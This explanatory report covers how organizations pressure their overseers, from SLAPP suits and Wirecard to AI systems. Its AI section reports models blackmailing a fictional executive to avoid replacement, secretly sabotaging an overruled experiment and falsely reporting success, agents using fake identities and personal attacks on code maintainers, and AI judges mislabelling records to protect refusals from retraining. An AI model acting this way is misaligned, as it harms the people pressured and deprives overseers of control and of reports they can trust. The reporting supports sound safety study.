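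A company's response to the accusation itself may reveal more than its treatment of the critic. An honest company can sue a critic and still let an outsider inspect its books, while a guilty one has a reason to refuse the inspection.

### When the critics are wrong

A company can have good reason to call its lawyers when a short seller accuses it of wrongdoing, because the short seller profits if the share price falls, whether or not the accusation is true. In August 2000, a man who was losing money on a bet against the technology company Emulex issued a fake press release in its name, claiming that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The shares lost about 60% of their value within minutes, before anyone could correct the story.

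*Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* links hedge funds' public campaigns to abnormal returns of about −7% for the targeted companies, mainly when the funds made specific allegations. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026), apparently from the same research, found no evidence that the funds' statements were manipulative.

Anonymous critics may be less reliable than named ones. The law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on companies and found that share prices typically fell and then recovered sharply, which suggests that many of the claims were misleading. A hedge fund that publishes under its own name risks its reputation, so a company should arouse more suspicion when it attacks such a critic without answering the allegations than when it tries to identify an anonymous one.

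### Europe's law against SLAPPs

In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims against public critics early, make claimants provide security for the critics' costs, and penalize abusive claims. eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* notes that the directive covers only civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications. The directive would not have stopped the criminal cases against Caruana Galizia, and it does not require countries to protect critics in purely domestic disputes.

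EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the anti-SLAPP directive into their own law. Van Houtert and Pasqua reported in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026) that only seven of the 26 countries bound by it had finished: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Hungary did not appear to have started. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries that had not reported complete laws, including Germany, Italy and Spain. They had two months to respond, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

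A country's rules can also disappoint the people they are meant to help. Granchet (2026), in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français*, reports that the French government's decree fell short of what free-speech advocates had hoped for. The Dutch bill makes only one change to civil procedure, on security for costs. Law professor Justin Borg-Barthet warns in Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* that significant gaps in protection remain.

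### American rules for whistleblowers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An SEC rule also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act encouraged employees to speak. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds revealed by sources outside management before the Act and 13% afterward, though the data cover only about two years after it passed. A protected employee can still miss promotions, and may lose her job if the fraud bankrupts the company.

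Financial rewards seemed to work better. A person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and collect 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards did not seem to attract many false claims. Since 2010, the SEC has also been able to reward people whose information leads to large penalties.

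California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

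The law offers no reward, and it does not specifically protect employees who go to journalists. The results from health care therefore give some reason to doubt that the law will bring many new reports. But AI researchers who fear a disaster may need less persuading to report it than an accountant who has found a false invoice.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and subpoenas

OpenAI, a human-run AI company, once required departing employees to promise never to criticize it. In May 2024, Vox reported that employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and that the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

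OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Another human-run AI company, Anthropic, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it was removing them.

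A ban on criticism can weaken oversight even if it hides no wrongdoing. A former employee bound by one cannot correct a public statement she knows is misleading, and the public cannot tell whether she is silent because she is satisfied or because she is not allowed to speak.

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to restructure, was suing it, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he had funded or coordinated with the critics. One of the nonprofits, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised reasonable questions about who was paying Encode, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit.

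This explains the questions about Musk better than it explains the rest. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also asked for his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting at the time. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

Calvin said Encode refused to hand over the documents and heard nothing more from OpenAI. California passed the law. But the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had also received a subpoena, said it could no longer find an insurer that would cover it against claims over what it published.

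## Why did Germany's financial regulator act against Wirecard's critics?

In February 2019, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new bets against the shares of Wirecard, a payments company that the Financial Times (FT) had linked to false accounting. In April, BaFin reported two journalists to prosecutors. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, soon after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Humans ran Wirecard, but the case is unusually useful because later inquiries questioned the regulators and saw many of their files.

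### Wirecard's business and its early critics

When a customer pays a shop by card, a licensed company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it on for a fee. Wirecard's own bank could do this in Europe. Elsewhere Wirecard had no licence, so it said it relied on partner companies, mainly three firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. It also reported large sums of cash held by trustees, which it said were security in case refunds or penalties cost the partners money.

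Wirecard's reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to just over €2 billion in 2018, according to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), the European Securities and Markets Authority's review of how German regulators had handled the company's accounts. In September 2018, Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

Critics had doubted the accounts for a decade. In 2008 an official of the shareholders' association SdK attacked them, and the authorities later prosecuted two men who had secretly bet against the shares. From 2015 the Financial Times asked in a blog series, among other things, why Wirecard had agreed to pay more than €300 million for Indian businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. In 2016 Zatarra, an unknown research firm, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering, and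 BaFin investigated traders who had bet against the shares around that time.

On 30 January 2019, the FT reported that a senior Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Two days later it reported that Rajah & Tann, a law firm hired by Wirecard, had found evidence of forgery. About $37 million seemed to have moved in and out of Wirecard subsidiaries through outside companies, which could make circular payments look like sales.

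### The ban, the complaint and the collapse

BaFin opened an investigation into suspected market manipulation on 1 February. On 18 February it banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. In its *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority*, BaFin justified the ban on the grounds that the shares had fallen from €167 to €99 in just over two weeks, short positions had grown, and earlier "short attacks" had also come with negative press reports. European rules allow such a ban when events seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence, and BaFin had never used this power before, according to Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG*.

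On 29 March, the FT reported that its reporters had visited the partner companies' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that some did not exist and others were tiny. On 10 April, BaFin filed its complaint against the journalists and several traders. Later that month, the FT reported that the three partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before depreciation, interest and tax. By Wirecard's own figures, that would leave about €15 million from the rest of its business. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020.

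In October 2019 the FT published a list of 34 clients whose payments Wirecard said it had sent through its Dubai partner. Eight had already stopped trading, and 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard then hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. In March 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no sign of manipulation, but KPMG's report, published in April, described missing evidence. Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for a balance of €1 billion.

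On 16 June, Wirecard's auditor EY told the company that the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion had said the confirmations were forged. Wirecard filed for insolvency nine days later.

### What BaFin had heard by February 2019

On 15 February, three days before the ban, BaFin responded to the FT's allegations by asking for an examination of Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The opposition politician Fabio De Masi noted that BaFin had also received documents from an anonymous source in late January, which contributed to its decision on the ban.

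Munich prosecutors also passed on to the regulator a claim from Wirecard's lawyers that journalists at another news organization had demanded money in return for not joining the criticism. No evidence for this has emerged. *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/28 III* (2021), a transcript from the German parliament's inquiry, records second-hand testimony from Marie Christine Geilfus, who had heard that the prosecutors thought a ban on short selling was better targeted than a halt to all trading.

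Elisabeth Roegele, the BaFin director responsible, handled the ban on short-selling Wirecard shares from Friday 15 to Monday 18 February, according to SdK (2021). That left little time to test the story. But *Anmerkungen zu einem möglichen Leerverkaufsverbot für Wirecard-Aktien* (2019), a note from Germany's central bank that was available that Friday, warned that the legal conditions for such bans are often not clearly met, and that a large fall in a share price is not automatically unjustified.

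BaFin's reliance on the company and the prosecutors is therefore the best-documented explanation for the ban. BaFin may have trusted the claim more because it came from prosecutors, although they had heard it from Wirecard's side. An overseer that hears the same claim from a company and from the police can easily mistake it for two independent reports.

The private panel that examined Wirecard's accounts had the same habit. In September 2016, an informant raised doubts about how Wirecard recorded money owed by and to its partners. The panel discussed other allegations with Wirecard and EY, and Wirecard hired an outside firm to investigate. The panel closed its examination in December after seeing only that firm's interim report. When a German magazine published similar doubts in February 2017, the panel asked Wirecard for information. Wirecard sent a press release, two short studies by analysts,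 a table of figures and a reminder that the article had appeared amid short-selling attacks. The panel took five days to decide that there was no concrete sign of false accounting.

### Two regulators and a gap between them

The panel, known as FREP, was a private association with first responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts. BaFin could request an examination, and could take it over if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. BaFin could, however, act against traders on its own.

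| Date | BaFin's action over the critics | Action over the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2019 | Opens a manipulation investigation | |
| 15 February 2019 | | BaFin asks FREP for an examination |
| 18 February 2019 | Bans new short positions | |
| 10 April 2019 | Files a criminal complaint | |
| 30 October 2019 | | FREP extends its work to the partner business |
| 6 July 2020 | | FREP finds the accounts false, after the insolvency |

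This division explains much of the difference in speed. FREP had about 15 experts and no powers suited to a criminal investigation, and it planned to wait for KPMG. BaFin knew too little about FREP's work to judge it. On 14 May 2020, two weeks after the KPMG report, BaFin still had no substantial doubts about how FREP was conducting the examination. BaFin also treated the parent company as a technology business, so its banking supervisors were responsible only for Wirecard's bank.

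Divided responsibility explains the slow examination of Wirecard's accounts better than it explains the ban on short selling. It does not explain why BaFin suspected the critics first, since BaFin's market-abuse powers also covered misleading statements by companies. In June 2020, BaFin used those powers to file a complaint against Wirecard over what the company had told investors about KPMG's work.

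ESMA concluded that both bodies had enough skilled staff and that FREP should have examined Wirecard again between 2016 and 2018. Its review covered the supervision of accounts but not short selling. ESMA had itself given the short-selling ban a favourable opinion in February 2019, so a thorough review of the ban would have meant judging its own decision too.

### Lobbyists, ministers and BaFin's own investors

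Politically connected people helped Wirecard. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former defence minister, spoke to Chancellor Angela Merkel about the company in September 2019, shortly before she raised its plans for China on a visit there. Klaus-Dieter Fritsche, who had coordinated the intelligence services in Merkel's office, arranged a meeting at that office for Wirecard managers the same month. Merkel later told the inquiry that the company had received no special treatment, according to the Daily Herald. AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), a dissenting report from a far-right opposition party, describes many expensive lobbyists whose job was to keep politicians happy.

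Both efforts came more than half a year after the ban, so they cannot have caused it. They show that Wirecard could reach the top of government, and it may have had earlier contacts that left no record.

BaFin answers to the finance ministry, so lobbyists might also influence it through the ministry. BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, 14 of them in the last two years, and sometimes reported before acting. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had changed any of BaFin's decisions, but it lacked a full record of phone calls between the ministry and BaFin. It still judged that BaFin only partly met European standards of independence, because the ministry could have objected to BaFin's planned actions at any time.

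Some BaFin employees also had money at stake. Between 2018 and mid-2020, a "very small proportion" of staff in the market-abuse team with access to inside information traded Wirecard shares or related products. BaFin said that nobody directly involved in supervising Wirecard had done so, and that a superior had reviewed every trade. But it did not track what its staff owned after hiring them, and it could not confirm whether members of its accounting team held Wirecard shares. Owning shares would have given them a reason to want the price to recover.

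In January 2021, BaFin reported an employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading, for selling products linked to Wirecard the day before the company disclosed the problem with its accounts. The trades are good evidence that BaFin's controls were weak, but they do little to explain why it imposed the short-selling ban, because someone trying to protect Wirecard's share price would be unlikely to sell.

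### A German success under foreign attack

Germany had few large technology companies, and Wirecard had just joined its leading share index. Bloomberg Law's *German ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021) covers a 675-page opposition report on how the authorities missed repeated signs of wrongdoing. A siege mentality would be a form of cultural capture, because officials would see the critics as Wirecard did.

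Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. FREP's media committee read five German newspapers and magazines, and BaFin's daily press summary included foreign media only in exceptional cases. Between April 2015 and November 2016, the FT's blog published 12 articles in its series on Wirecard. Staff who read mostly German papers would have learned of the allegations late, and often through stories about short sellers attacking a German company.

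Ordinary office routine could produce the same reading list without patriotism. The pride explanation would be more convincing if BaFin had treated a foreign company differently in similar circumstances, but it had never used the power in any other case. Pride may have made Wirecard's story easier to believe, but it is hard to show that it did more.

### Why EY approved the accounts

EY became Wirecard's auditor in 2009 and approved its accounts for every year through 2018. Rajah & Tann's investigation led Wirecard to correct its 2017 revenue by only €1.5 million out of €1.5 billion, and EY had "no objections" to the corrections, according to a document published by Fabio De Masi.

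The FT reported in June 2020 that EY had failed for three years to ask a Singapore bank directly about money it supposedly held for Wirecard, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors. Forged papers can fool a careful person, but inquiries with the banks during the 2019 audit exposed the forgery, which suggests that asking earlier would have worked too. EY also depended on Wirecard for its fee, though nobody has shown that this is why it accepted the trustee's documents.

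In 2023, Germany's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest in Germany. The fine was tiny compared with the losses. The ban probably cost EY much more than the fine.

### The trial, the claims and the reforms

The trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers began in Munich in December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing billions in revenue so that banks would keep lending to a loss-making company, and put the damage at more than €3 billion, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Ex-Wirecard-Chef* (2026). Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reported that the judges are using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing.

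Braun denies the charges. He says the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, stole its profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge called Braun's account speculation and said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to wallstreet-online's *Richter zerpflücken Brauns Opferthese*. In December, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that a verdict was due on 14 January 2027.

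Shareholders are unlikely to be compensated from what is left of the company. Germany's highest civil court ruled in November 2025 that their damages claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors, and MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported that about 50,000 of them would probably get nothing. Investors and the insolvency administrator have also sued EY.

Parliament's inquiry blamed EY and the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, among others, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). BaFin's president and Roegele both left in 2021. A law passed that year abolished the two-stage system, and since January 2022 BaFin has examined accounts itself, with stronger powers to investigate. The reforms also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, raised auditors' liability and required listed companies to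 change auditors after ten years. The ten-year limit would hardly have helped with Wirecard, since EY's tenth audit of the company covered 2018.

### What outsiders could see in February 2019

Outsiders did not yet know about the empty partner offices, the missing bank statements or the story that prosecutors had passed to BaFin. But they could know that Wirecard's own lawyers had reportedly found forgery, and that Singapore's police had searched its offices on 8 February. They could also look again at Wirecard's Indian purchase. The FT had reported in January 2018 that a Mauritius fund with unknown owners bought the main Indian business for $37 million and, six weeks later, sold it to Wirecard, together with some loss-making currency exchange kiosks, for $326 million.

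Each of these facts could have had an innocent explanation. A few employees in Singapore might have forged contracts to meet their targets, and the small correction in March seemed to fit that explanation. Wirecard might have paid far too much in India because its managers were careless or in a hurry to expand. Traders might have known when critical articles would appear and traded on that knowledge, as critics with hidden positions had done in 2008. EY had approved the accounts every year, and FREP had found nothing wrong with those for 2014.

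BaFin imposed the ban in response to a falling share price, growing short positions and an untested accusation, all of which could occur at an honest company or a fraudulent one. The ban still seemed to support the innocent explanations, and Wirecard's shares soared on the news, according to Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock* (2019). Investors who thought the ban meant BaFin had checked the accounts were mistaken, because BaFin had asked FREP to start checking them only three days earlier.

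## Have AI systems tried to influence those who check them?

The evidence about AI systems is newer and much thinner than that about companies like Wirecard. Most of it comes from experiments with invented companies, and the rest from two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents pressured real people. Neither incident involved an AI-run organization.

### Threats against a fictional executive

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of experiments called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known one, a model managed the email of an invented company. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models tested threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. The executive, who could switch the system off, was an internal overseer.

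Anthropic tested 16 models and found, in a passage quoted by Willison, that models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct in at least some cases. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

The scenario was contrived. The researchers had left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, and had put the affair in a small set of emails where it was hard to miss. A real inbox holds thousands of routine messages, and a real system could raise its objection with someone else. The 96% result shows that models could arrive at blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but it is not an estimate of how often AI agents threaten their managers.

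The models may also have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. Anthropic examined this by asking Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was in a test. This is evidence against the model merely playing along, though the beliefs a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour.

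Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of that improvement could come from training on artificial scenarios like those in the test. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

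Anthropic also compared kinds of training. Training on examples of good conduct in scenarios close to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. That result is more reassuring because those examples were quite unlike the test.

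A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safe behavior if the model can tell it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that represent being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### False reports to a project leader

Lynch and colleagues also looked for misconduct that, unlike a threat to an executive, overseers would not notice. In one invented workplace, an AI agent on a research team objected to an experiment, and the project's leader overruled it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent, it interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it reported success and admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

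Ten of the other eleven models sometimes interfered openly but hid nothing in 200 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce misconduct and adjusted this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts therefore show that such concealment can recur but are a poor way to rank the models.

In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found signs that the company was overstating a safety result. The company's leaders told it to drop the matter, but Claude gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question to outside researchers. This was drift, but it left outsiders better informed, so an AI system that influences people around its overseers is not always trying to weaken oversight.

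### Two incidents with real people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they oversee outside contributors in a small way. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier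 messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, which occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one continuous effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

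AISI's staff did much to create the conditions. They gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules. Nobody gave the agents instructions for or against deception. AISI adds that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

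In the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI also leaves open how far the model recognized that its targets were real people. The public account comes almost entirely from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. But GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms, and AISI plans an outside review by METR.

The agent was trying to complete its task, and AISI reports no attempt by the agent to protect itself from correction. The agent's motive made no difference to the maintainer. An agent trying to get a permit approved may pressure an inspector for equally ordinary reasons.

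In the earlier incident, in February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He did not reverse it, and the agent later posted an apology.

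The agent's operator came forward anonymously and said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. He also released the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. If his account is true, he shaped the agent's behavior and then left it unsupervised. Because he is anonymous, outsiders cannot rule out that he played a larger part.

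### How well AI persuades

Pressure failed in both incidents, but persuasion can work without threats or false names. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. Participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

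Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, while AI moved them by about 13 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for cash prizes. After they had practised against the AI, it was still 4.1 points ahead. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

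The AI seems to be more persuasive because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which partners had made things up. An overseer who relies on her impression of a conversation would have the same trouble.

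In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and AI increased them by 21.3%.

When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A regulator usually decides long after a single conversation, so one chat would have little effect on the decision. An agent that wrote to the regulator every week might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

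The participants were survey volunteers with no duty to check anything, and no study has repeated the experiment with auditors or inspectors. Knowing more about the issue gave participants only slight protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

### Comments that machines wrote

People have already used software to write to regulators in other people's names. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on internet regulation were fake. Campaigns funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a college student who favoured the opposite policy submitted another 7.7 million. This happened before modern language models, so mass impersonation does not require them.

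Language models add variety to mass-produced comments. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance proposal from Idaho, more than half of the comments the federal agency received. When he asked people to tell these comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then withdrew the comments.

A more recent case involved a real campaign against rules to discourage the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered the rules in 2025 and received more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not sent any comments.

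The board narrowly rejected the rules, but it might have done so anyway, since the gas industry and many residents opposed them. Three denials don't show what share of the 20,000 was false, and using AI to polish a letter that someone wants to send is not fraud. People chose the goal and the target in all these cases, so the cases are evidence of what an AI-run organization could do cheaply, but not of AI systems deciding to do it.

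### Pressure on an AI auditor

AI systems also check others' work, so an organization may try to influence them. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave language models the role of an auditor reviewing a manufacturer's accounts. The study tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level on six cases in which the company seemed to have set aside too little money for future losses. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

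Each model gave its own estimate and was then told, without any new evidence, that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. The critic was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. Under auditing standards, a client's unsupported opinion does not count as evidence.

The table gives the average change in five of the settings when the critic called the estimate too high, the direction the client would want. Each number is a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's.

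| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | −14 | −20 | −12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | −52 | −17 | −45 | 0 |

In the case of the unpaid bills, if Sonnet 5.5 moved by its average, a comment from the partner would lower its estimate by about $220,000, while the same comment from the client would have no effect. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards caution, raising their estimates by 8% to 23% of the gap when the partner said they were too low.

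Most models gave the outside reviewer about as much weight as a colleague, so membership of the firm cannot explain the pattern. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one.

The client's financial officer sometimes also hinted at a future job. Compared with a message containing small talk, a hint of a job or a promotion made the model move less towards the critic's view, by 5.8% of the gap. With such a hint, the share of cases that the model referred to a superior also rose by 41 percentage points. Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always called the client's hint a threat to their independence. They said this less often of the partner's hint about promotion, and Opus never did. But both hints included praise, which may by itself have made some models less willing to change their estimates.

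These results are encouraging about crude pressure from clients, but real clients have better methods. They can appeal to the auditor's superiors, as Enron did at Andersen, and an AI auditor is most likely to obey a partner. They can also send documents. When Wang supplied documents supporting the company's explanation, the models' estimates were lower by 9% to 70% of the gap, and the difference was largest for Astra. Auditors should respond to evidence, but the documents they are given can be forged, as they were at Wirecard.

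The experiment used one invented client and a single push to change the answer, with no argument given. There was no correct answer, so it measures changes in the answers, not their accuracy. Wang did not test human auditors the same way.

### What changes when the influence comes from AI

One thing AI changes is how long it takes to write to officials. An official who spends ten minutes on each letter needs about four working weeks to read 1,000 of them, and an AI agent can write that many in an afternoon, each tailored to its reader. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted, before there was much evidence, that AI systems would have several advantages in persuasion: they don't tire, can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, and can play many roles. Researchers have since shown that AI systems can be persuasive in conversation, and in AISI's incident an agent used several identities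 without being told to. It is still conjecture that a large volume of tailored contact would change what regulators decide.

The same paper notes that AI systems have no reputation to protect. A manager who threatens an inspector risks his career and perhaps prison, while the matplotlib agent could attack a maintainer and keep operating. Its operator could still have been liable, so the owners of an AI-run organization have reason to restrain their agents if they know what the agents are doing. An AI overseer also has no career to advance, which protects it from some temptations, as the response to the job hint suggests, but the firm that supplies it may fear losing the client.

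AI systems might next try to influence courts and legislatures. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to sign contracts, bring lawsuits and eventually help to write and interpret the rules that govern them. His argument is about what more capable systems would find useful, and he gives no example of an agent suing a critic or lobbying for its own freedom.

The overseer and the organization may run on the same model, a situation with no close human equivalent. Suppose two reviewers each miss one false invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the rate stays at one in ten. Some regulators already use general-purpose models from large suppliers, so they are likely to share models with organizations they oversee.

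Shared values, like shared mistakes, can make an AI system an unreliable judge of another. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether it had followed its operator's instructions, and the right answer was always no. When the researchers said that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Sonnet 4.6 answered wrongly 82.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 74.4%. When they said that a "yes" would be used this way instead, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3% on the same records.

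Models from four other companies gave the wrong answer between 1% and 14% of the time. The researchers chose subjects on which Claude models hold strong views, so other models might do worse on other subjects. A stricter definition of the labels cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%. When the judges could also decline to answer, they usually did, but some still gave the wrong answer. Opus 4.8 was protecting conduct it approved of, not its own records, so a check by a different model from the same developer may not be independent.

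These judges already agreed with the system they were judging, so no one had to influence them. Wang raises a related worry about AI agents that review each other's work. If each defers to the other's unsupported opinion, their records will show two reviewers in agreement, and a person reading them won't be able to tell that neither had new evidence.

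## Which rules keep overseers independent?

Overseers who depend on an organization for fees, jobs or information tend to go easier on it. Governments have tried many rules to reduce that dependence, but researchers have tested few of them well. The best test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator let four economists change how some factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

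### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The original rules looked strict. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

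But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

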